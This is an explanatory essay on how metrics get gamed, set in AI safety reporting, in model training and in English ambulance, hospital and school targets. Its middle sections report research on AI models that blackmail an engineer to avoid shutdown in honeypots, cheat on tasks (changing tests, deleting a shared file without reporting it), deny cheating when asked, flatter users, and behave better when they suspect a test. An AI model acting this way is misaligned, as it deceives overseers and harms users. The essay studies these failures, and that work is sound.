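OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages for handling potential violence against others. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass a limited subset of cases on for deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk. Each stage has a threshold, and changing any threshold changes the final count.

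In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and about a dozen employees reviewed it. Some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them under the older criteria, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI closed the account instead, and its owner later killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If safety were measured by the number of accounts closed, the June decision would have counted as a success.

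O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a February 2026 letter to Canadian ministers that reviewers had not identified the credible and imminent planning that the threshold required. Some months before the letter, the company had loosened its criteria so that it could refer an account even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, and promised to reassess the automated systems' thresholds periodically.

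In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether referrals increased, and any increase might come from the looser criteria for referral alone. English ambulance services had similar discretion in deciding which calls were life-threatening.

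OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. In one, police in Brazil accused a farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral adds one to the count whether it saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail.

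These decisions are especially difficult because dangerous users are rare. If OpenAI wrongly referred one in every million of its 900 million users, it would report 900 innocent people, several times its total referrals for the quarter. Referring so few people requires a strict threshold, which will miss some dangerous people. The Tumbler Ridge case put pressure on OpenAI to refer more people, and it can easily present a rising count as a response. Wrongful referrals are less visible because the people affected may never learn why the police came.

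Better figures may come from the Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised to publish every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not listed the metrics it will include or committed to publishing referrals by country. Other changes will make comparisons over time harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence. Referrals could then fall either because this calms some users or because it leaves reviewers with less evidence.

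### Child-safety reports

US law has required online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material for much longer. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 reports about 3,252 pieces a year earlier. Reports grew 79-fold while pieces of content grew only 23-fold, because a typical report covered three or four pieces in 2024 and one in 2025. If OpenAI had bundled its reports as it did in 2024, it would have sent about 21,700 for the 2025 content.

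The number of reports doesn't match the number of offenders either. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that several reports can concern the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes supplemental reports. Wired also quoted the company as linking the increase to greater review capacity, more products that accept image uploads, and a growing number of users, all of which could raise the number of reports without a higher rate of abuse among users.

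A large number of reports can also be of little use to the police. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon. Amazon had found the material while scanning data for training its AI models, but did not provide details of where the data came from. NCMEC said it could not act on these reports, whereas AI-related reports from other companies contained usable information. Amazon said it had removed the material before training and had deliberately used a cautious threshold that produced many false positives.

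The scanning was worthwhile, since it kept abusive images out of the training data. But the law gives companies more reason to send a report than to make it useful. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure, while federal law lets the provider decide much of what a report contains. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, companies are measured on sending the report but not on making it useful.

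Better detection can even reduce the number of flags. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that it estimated would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. Reviewers would have about 480 fewer harmless images to check, but a manager who judged the system by its number of flags would think it had become about half as good.

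## Can the assistant itself learn to satisfy the metric?

In the public services, people gamed the measures. With an AI assistant, the developer can train the model directly to score well on a measure, so a poor measure can distort the assistant's behaviour without anyone intending it.

The distortion can also spread further. Each English ambulance service had its own staff and habits, but one AI model may serve millions of people, so a habit it picks up in training can affect them all at once.

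### From a score to a habit

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning works. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behavior.

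Suppose a developer trains the insurer's assistant on 100 questions about whether a policy covers a treatment. The correct answer is yes for 60 and no for 40. Customers give a thumbs-up to 90% of correct yeses and 30% of correct noes. They also give one to 80% of wrong yeses, because they don't yet know the answer is wrong. The table compares an accurate assistant with one that always says yes.

| | Accurate assistant | Always says yes |
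|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up | 66% | 86% |
| Combined score, with 40% of the weight on accuracy | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| Combined score, with 30% of the weight on accuracy | 76.2 | 78.2 |

Once accuracy has less than a third of the weight, training favours the assistant that always says yes. The developer could cause this without changing how it measures accuracy, because adding a new signal reduces accuracy's share of the weight. Saying yes is also easier to learn than reading the policy correctly, so the model may start doing it early in training.

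A model can learn to satisfy a metric without understanding how it is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

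On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, especially for people's mental health.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both accounts were early assessments,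 and neither shows how much of the shift came from the ratings.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on standard test sets, including those for behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

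The user trial was also a weak check for this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had been trained to get. A model that has learned to please people will probably score well on such ratings.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI decided to launch it despite these impressions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

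By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. A sycophancy test would have addressed the specific gap, but the change to launch decisions is broader because it lets a tester's concern count before anyone has built a metric for it.

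### Training on cases like the test

A developer that finds a fault in a model can write a test for it and train the model until it passes. Anthropic tried this after earlier research found that AI models in a fictional setting sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The setting was a honeypot, in which a model acting as an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

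*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
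| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training the model to copy good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though the training cases closely resembled the test. Including the reasons for that behaviour worked much better. To get examples with reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about values such as honesty while it wrote them, then removed those instructions before training.

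The models in the last two rows have nearly the same score, but they did not behave equally well in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

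An insurer that saw only the honeypot score would have no reason to prefer one model over the other. Training on cases like the test had also made the test less useful, since it could no longer reveal the remaining faults. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways.

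The advice data worked only when Claude rewrote its draft answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

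What a model has already learned about its values may explain part of this. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave.

The researchers tried many versions of their training data and compared them on the same honeypots, so some of the best scores may reflect luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The separate audit is stronger evidence for the advice data. Anthropic tested mainly its own mid-sized and smaller models, and it does not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

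Training against tests can also produce broader improvements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once, covering ten faults that included deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Using several tests of the same fault may make it harder to succeed with a shortcut that works on only one, but researchers already knew how to measure these faults.

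Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new faults that have appeared since the original blackmail research, with leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments.

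### How often do agents cheat on tasks?

Training can also teach a model to take shortcuts. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "reward hacking" when a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. For example, an agent might change a test so that faulty code passes.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's results with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

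| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A metric that recorded only whether the space was free would have counted the run as a success.

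Small differences in the table mean little. For example, Faisal reports a 95% range of about 1% to 8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check the scenarios.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. The insurer therefore can't apply a rate from the tracker to its own claims.

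*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can inflate a completion rate. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and checked every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest passes. Some models' scores were inflated as much as fivefold. A model whose 50% pass rate was inflated fivefold would honestly solve only 10% of tasks, fewer than a model that passed 20% without cheating.

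Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given the instructions.

Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

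Agents that work together can also copy each other's shortcuts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when its label said that it had been rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

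For an assistant that pays claims, a completion rate is therefore only as reliable as the check that claims were settled correctly. If the insurer counts a claim as settled when the assistant marks it closed, the assistant could improve the rate by closing difficult claims without settling them. Someone has to check whether the right customer received the right amount. If several agents share a record of past work, Vaid's results suggest that the insurer should also remove any cheat it detects from that record, since labelling it as wrong may not stop other agents from copying it.

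### When a model suspects a test

Models' outputs increasingly include statements that they may be being tested. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that such statements were more common from Claude Mythos 5.2 than from other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

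English hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waiting times, and an assistant could similarly behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects 90% of tests, its measured rate is about 0.6%. If a later version suspects 98% of them, the measured rate falls by two-thirds, to about 0.2%, but customers, whose conversations never look like tests, would still get the 5% rate.

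A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently, because it might have acted well anyway. The question is whether its behaviour depends on what it thinks an evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, found a way to measure this.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader, the system that scores its answers, preferred one coding style while the user or developer preferred another. The second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the first style in 80% of its answers and the second used it in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored the grader would show no gap in the grader's favour.

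The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in training. The gap generally grew as training went on, while the model's preference for other authorities changed little. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but needed it to finish the task. The later version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion than the earlier version's did.

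These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment does not show how often a released assistant behaves this way. As a check on the method, the researchers also measured a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model. A model that follows the grader may score very well on safety tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that a good score then doesn't distinguish it from a model that behaves well for better reasons.

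A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting how often it voices suspicion is an imperfect measure of how often it suspects one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A drop in voiced suspicion could therefore mean that the model suspects fewer tests or that it writes down less of its reasoning.

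Pre-release tests have already missed serious faults. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company does not attribute this to the models recognising the tests. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help catch the same fault again, but training future models on similar exercises could make a good result less informative, as it did with the honeypots.

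## What happened when public services replaced one target with another?

By 2015, nearly half of emergency calls to English ambulance services had an eight-minute response target, which services were supposed to meet 75% of the time. The most urgent calls, "Red 1", made up only about 3% of all emergency calls. The other calls with this target, "Red 2", made up 40–45%.

Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, describe how this deadline affected dispatching. For Red 2 calls, the clock started no later than 60 seconds after someone answered the phone, even if the call handler was still asking questions. Dispatchers therefore sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong, and sometimes sent several to the same patient so that one would arrive in time. The first to arrive was often a paramedic in a car, who stopped the clock but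 couldn't take the patient to hospital. Other callers waited longer because the vehicles they needed were busy. None of this involved false records, unlike the altering of response times in the early 2000s.

The medical case for such a broad eight-minute target was also weak. Faster help saves lives after a cardiac arrest, but only 0.6% of emergency calls are for cardiac arrests. Turner and colleagues cite a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found no difference in death rates when the response took longer than eight minutes.

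NHS England, which runs the country's health service, set up the Ambulance Response Programme in 2015. The programme first gave call handlers more time to assess calls, then changed the call categories and their targets.

### A controlled test of slower dispatch

In the first phase, handlers could spend up to 180 seconds on a call before the clock started, and one service tried longer limits. The most urgent calls were exempt. Handlers began with three questions about breathing and consciousness, and sent a vehicle immediately if the answers suggested a cardiac arrest.

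Four services adopted the change in October 2015, and four others agreed to carry on as before. Turner and colleagues compared weekly figures from the two groups between October 2014 and April 2016. They adjusted for the season, the number of calls and the hours ambulances lost queuing at hospitals. The comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, though it wasn't a randomised trial.

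Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, five showed no significant change and two got worse. This count leaves out effects that the evaluators considered an inevitable result of longer assessment.

The share of Red 2 calls that pilot services reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6 percentage points compared with the control group. But the clock could now start two minutes later. An ambulance that arrives nine and a half minutes after the call misses the deadline if the clock starts after one minute, but meets it if the clock starts after three. Turner and colleagues argue that the later start gave the pilot services no advantage, because they also waited longer before sending a vehicle.

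The time from the start of the call to the first arrival is a better check, since it doesn't depend on when the clock starts. For Red 2 calls, the median wait didn't change, but the slowest responses got faster. The time within which 95% of patients got a response fell by nearly three minutes straight away and then by about eight seconds a week. For the less urgent "Green 2" calls, the median wait rose by about two and a half minutes.

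The clearest gain was in the number of vehicles dispatchers assigned. The table shows how Turner and colleagues estimated the weekly effect for all of England.

| Type of call | Calls per week | Fewer vehicles assigned per call | Vehicles made available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 3,570 | 0.10 | 357 |
| Red 2 | 64,995 | 0.06 | 3,900 |
| Green 2 | 49,883 | 0.12 | 5,986 |
| Total | 118,448 | | 10,243 |

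The total of 10,243 counts each time a vehicle became available, however briefly, so it does not mean that ambulances could reach 10,243 more patients. Dispatchers had previously recalled many of the extra vehicles before they arrived, and the number that reached Red 2 calls didn't change. Still, when dispatchers don't send a vehicle to the wrong place, it is free for the next call.

The services reported no serious incidents that they linked to the change. In London, which had started earlier, the share of cardiac arrests that handlers placed in the top category rose only slightly, from 63.9% to 65%. Most of the 584 staff who answered a survey thought their service was managing demand better, although a few dismissed the programme as another way to manipulate response figures.

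### New categories without a comparison group

The second phase began in three services in 2016. Its first version put more than 70% of calls into a single "amber" group, which gave dispatchers little help in deciding whom to reach first. A revised version in October 2016 used four categories and put only 6–11% of calls into the most urgent one.

Services that still used the old categories could not act as a control group, because a Category 2 call had no equivalent under the old system. Turner and colleagues therefore wrote that they could not call the new model "better" or "worse", only different. Response times held fairly steady in the three services and got worse elsewhere, but this might have had other causes. For example, West Midlands was also changing its mix of cars and ambulances.

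The evaluation also couldn't show whether more patients survived. Services routinely reported patient outcomes only for cardiac arrest, and the monthly numbers were too small to detect an effect over a few months.

Ministers approved the new system in July 2017, and all ten mainland services were using it by November. The table compares its standards with the July 2026 results from NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). The 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of patients get a response.

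| Category | Average: standard | Average: July 2026 | 90th percentile: standard | 90th percentile: July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: life-threatening | 7 min | 8 min 0 s | 15 min | 14 min 23 s |
| 2: emergency | 18 min | 29 min 49 s | 40 min | 1 h 0 min 39 s |
| 3: urgent | none | 1 h 51 min | 2 h | 4 h 20 min |
| 4: less urgent | none | 2 h 25 min | 3 h | 5 h 37 min |

Every minute saved improves an average response time, but it improves the result against a cut-off only if it brings a response within the limit. Suppose one service reaches eight patients in seven minutes and two in an hour, and another reaches all ten in nine minutes. The first reaches 80% of its patients within the old cut-off, which meets the target, and the second reaches none. Their average times are 17.6 minutes and nine minutes, so the second service ranks higher under the new measure.

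The new rules also changed what stops the clock for patients in Categories 2 to 4 who need to go to hospital. Only a vehicle that can take them there counts, so services can no longer stop the clock by sending a car.

For Category 1 calls, services still measure response time to the first vehicle's arrival, because the patient may need resuscitation at once, but they also report how long the transporting ambulance takes. The second time can be much longer. In the first months, East Midlands reached Category 1 patients in an average of 8 minutes 44 seconds, but those who needed transport waited an average of 21 minutes 29 seconds for it. In West Midlands, the averages were 6 minutes 49 seconds and 8 minutes 19 seconds.

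### What the 2018 review found

NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* covers the first months of the national system, which included a difficult winter. Across all callers, the time until help arrived changed very little, even though the new standards allowed far more time for many calls.

Category 2 was larger than planned. In the trials it had contained 41% of calls under one of the two triage systems and 53% under the other. After the national launch, its share ranged from 44% to 61%, depending on the service. A category that contains most calls gives dispatchers little idea of whom to help first.

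Staff reports suggest that some staff upgraded Category 3 calls to Category 2 because the response standards seemed so far apart, at about 18 minutes for Category 2 and two hours for Category 3. But the 18 minutes was an average, while the two hours was a limit for 90% of patients. The comparable limit for Category 2 was 40 minutes. If this account is right, staff were distorting the categories to protect patients, not to improve a score. The evidence is anecdotal, and winter illness or differences between the triage systems could also explain the extra Category 2 calls. NHS England responded by adding a 60-minute average for Category 3 as an indicator, but not as a formal standard.

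More people may also have rung back to ask where their ambulance was. The review used the gap between the numbers of calls and incidents as a rough measure of repeat calls. This gap grew from 18.6% to 30.1% in London and also grew in most other services. Most services switched in autumn, so the review couldn't separate the effect of longer deadlines from that of winter delays. Services began using scripts that told callers what to expect and asked them to ring again only if the patient's condition changed.

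The review also recommended that a defibrillator should no longer stop the clock. Having one at the scene can be vital in a cardiac arrest, but it doesn't mean that an ambulance crew has arrived.

Another debate was whether to use an ordinary mean or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme times so that a few data errors or exceptional delays can't distort it. London calculated both over 13 weeks. It would have met the required averages for Categories 1 and 2 in 12 of those weeks with the trimmed mean, compared with five with the ordinary mean. NHS England kept the ordinary mean because it wanted very long waits to affect the published figure.

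A 90th percentile can also hide very long waits, because it doesn't show how long the longest 10% lasted. The review therefore added counts of patients who waited more than two or three times the limit. South Central had 5,740 Category 2 incidents in Christmas week of 2017. The patient waited over 80 minutes in 236 of them and over two hours in 98.

Two information specialists also visited all ten ambulance services and checked the computer code behind the new figures. They found only minor errors, but procedures for controlling later changes to the data ranged from well audited to "extremely limited". This was a serious weakness because services had altered response times under the old target. Each specialist also came from one of the ten services, so they were checking their colleagues' work.

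### How the new standards have fared

Ambulance services have mostly missed the 2017 standards in recent years. According to NHS England, they last met the seven-minute average for Category 1 in April 2021, although they have met the 15-minute limit every month since December 2024. In July 2026, the 15-minute limit was the only one of the six standards they met.

NHS England temporarily relaxed its target for the average Category 2 ambulance response from 18 minutes to 30. In October 2025 the average was 32 minutes 37 seconds, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. That missed the relaxed target but was nearly ten minutes faster than a year earlier. Category 2 responses in April 2026 were the quickest for five years, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) for that month, but they had slowed again by July.

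These misses don't show that the new measures are badly designed, because a better measure can only improve how a service uses the ambulances it has. In 2016 English ambulances lost about 606,000 hours waiting to hand over patients at hospitals, and in July 2026 an average handover still took 28 minutes. Services were also missing the old eight-minute target before it ended, so the misses don't show that the change caused the delays.

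### Wales lowered its target, then changed it

The Welsh government kept its eight-minute ambulance response target but lowered the share of calls that had to meet it from 75% to 65% and then 60%. The ambulance service missed the target at all three levels. For 2008–09 the government kept the 60% target and added two more, 70% within nine minutes and 75% within ten.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes an official review that blamed the failure on weak leadership, inflexible shifts, old ambulances and botched purchases of vehicles and computer systems. Lowering the target fixed none of these problems. The review pointed to English services that had recovered from similar problems, including London, which rose from 40% to 75.1% through an improvement plan. These services also faced stronger penalties, so the comparison cannot separate the effect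 of keeping the target from that of enforcing it.

Wales made a more fundamental change in October 2015, when it reserved the eight-minute target for a much smaller group of calls. In July 2025 it went further, creating a separate "purple" category for cardiac and respiratory arrests and judging the response mainly by the share of patients whose heart was beating again when they reached hospital. Bevan and Hamblin had recommended this kind of measure in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. They reasoned that if reported response times improved but the number of patients whose hearts were restarted did not, someone should ask how the service had achieved the faster times.

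The new Welsh measure is much closer to what patients care about, but it is also noisier. Suppose crews try to resuscitate 250 people a month and restart the heart in 20% of cases on average. The monthly figure would usually vary between about 15% and 25% by chance alone. A rise from 18% one month to 22% the next would mean very little, so the first few months of results can't show whether the change has worked. The figure also depends on whom crews try to resuscitate. If they stopped attempting the least hopeful cases, the success rate would rise even though no more people were saved.

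### What happened when a target lapsed

English ambulance services also had a target of reaching 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones. From April to September 2004, this target did not count towards their star ratings.

| Period | Services that met the 95% level, out of 31 | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 18 | 79% |
| 2002–03 | 13 | 78% |
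| 2003–04 | 11 | 75% |
| April–September 2004, no target | 7 | 70% |

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* links the last fall to the end of the target. That is plausible, particularly as those six months did not include winter, when demand is usually highest. But performance had already been falling for two years while the target was in force. The old target had been a minor part of the star ratings, and services may already have been concentrating on the eight-minute target, which mattered much more. No group of services kept the old target, so we can't tell how much of the last fall would have happened anyway.

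### Why the four-hour target stayed

The four-hour target for emergency departments remained in place despite a serious attempt to replace it. In June 2018 Theresa May, then prime minister, asked NHS England to review the main waiting-time standards. Its medical director, Stephen Powis, led the review.

The objections were similar to those against the eight-minute target. The four-hour target is the same for a patient with a sprained ankle as for one with sepsis. It also gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has been in the department for four hours, because a five-hour stay and a 15-hour stay count as the same failure. Hospitals had also been admitting or discharging many patients just before the deadline.

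From May 2019, 14 hospital trusts tested the average time patients spent in the emergency department as an alternative to the four-hour target, and stopped publishing their four-hour results. In December 2020 NHS England proposed replacing the target with ten measures, including the average wait and the share of patients who stayed more than 12 hours.

The government never adopted this plan. In September 2022 the health secretary, Thérèse Coffey, said the four-hour target would stay. A recovery plan in January 2023 set an interim goal of 76% by March 2024, well below the original 95%. The 14 test trusts went back to reporting four-hour results in spring 2023.

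Several things worked against the change. The pandemic transformed emergency departments and interrupted the test before anyone could learn much from it. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine had warned in 2019 that abandoning the target could endanger patients. Waits were also getting much longer, so a government that dropped its best-known measure would have seemed to be hiding the problem. The public can easily understand a promise of four hours, but patients can infer less about their own wait from an average of, say, three and a half hours.

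Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target had reduced deaths, even though it caused some unnecessary admissions. They did not test an average, so their study can't show whether the replacement would have saved more or fewer lives.

### From a pass mark to Progress 8

English secondary schools moved away from a cut-off in 2016. Until then, the main published measure was the share of pupils who got at least five GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, at grade C or above, including English and maths. A school's score could rise when a pupil moved from a D to a C, but not when one moved from an F to a D or from a B to an A.

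Judging schools by pass rates gave them a reason to concentrate on pupils near the borderline. Simon Burgess and colleagues examined results for a whole year group in 2005 and found that this lowered the exam results of pupils with very low ability, who were unlikely to reach the pass mark even with extra help.

Progress 8 compares each pupil with others across England who had similar results at the end of primary school. It works in three steps:

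1. Add up the pupil's points in eight subjects, counting English and maths twice.
2. Subtract the average total for pupils with similar primary-school results, then divide by ten.
3. Average these scores across the school.

If a pupil's total is 53 and similar pupils average 50, the pupil scores +0.3. One grade higher in history adds 0.1, whether the pupil was close to failing or already near the top. The measure removes the special reward for improving borderline pupils' grades, but it's harder to show that teachers changed how they divided their time, because every state secondary school switched at about the same time and the government was also introducing harder exams and a new grading scale. The government also kept publishing the share of pupils who passed English and maths, so one cut-off remained.

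Schools soon found other ways to gain points. Progress 8 allowed some vocational qualifications to fill up to three of the eight places. One was the European Computer Driving Licence, a test of basic computer skills that some schools taught in a few days. Pupils tended to get higher grades in it than in their GCSEs, and more than 100,000 took it in 2016. Some no doubt learned something useful, but others probably took it mainly because it raised the school's score. The government later stopped counting it.

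Because Progress 8 is an average, one very low score can also lower a school's result. In a year group of 100, for example, 99 pupils might average zero while the last stops attending and gets no grades. If similar pupils average 40 points, that pupil scores −4, which lowers the school's result to −0.04. If the pupil leaves the school's roll before the official count in January, the result returns to zero.

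Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, found that about 19,000 pupils left their school's roll between January 2016 and January 2017, as they approached their final exam year. Around half didn't reappear at another state school. Some had moved abroad, gone to a private school or chosen home education, so the figures don't measure how many pupils schools pushed out. The problem was worth investigating, but the figures don't show that Progress 8 caused it, because schools also had a reason to remove weak pupils under its predecessor, the pass-rate measure. In 2018 the government limited how far a single pupil's very low score could count, which reduced but didn't eliminate the incentive to remove weak pupils.

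Progress 8 also has a practical weakness because, unlike a simple pass rate, it needs earlier test results for every pupil. The government cancelled the primary tests in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so it couldn't calculate scores for the pupils who finished secondary school in 2025 and 2026.

### What the cases have in common

Only one of these changes had a planned comparison group whose results researchers could use.

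| Change | Comparison group | Main difficulty in judging the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Longer assessment of ambulance calls, 2015–16 | Yes, four services that did not change | The clock started later |
| New ambulance categories, from 2016 | No | Old and new categories did not match |
| Lower Welsh ambulance targets, 2004–05 | No, only a rough comparison with England | England also had stronger penalties |
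| Lapsed English target, 2004 | No | Performance was already falling |
| Welsh measure of restarted hearts, 2025 | No | Monthly numbers are small |
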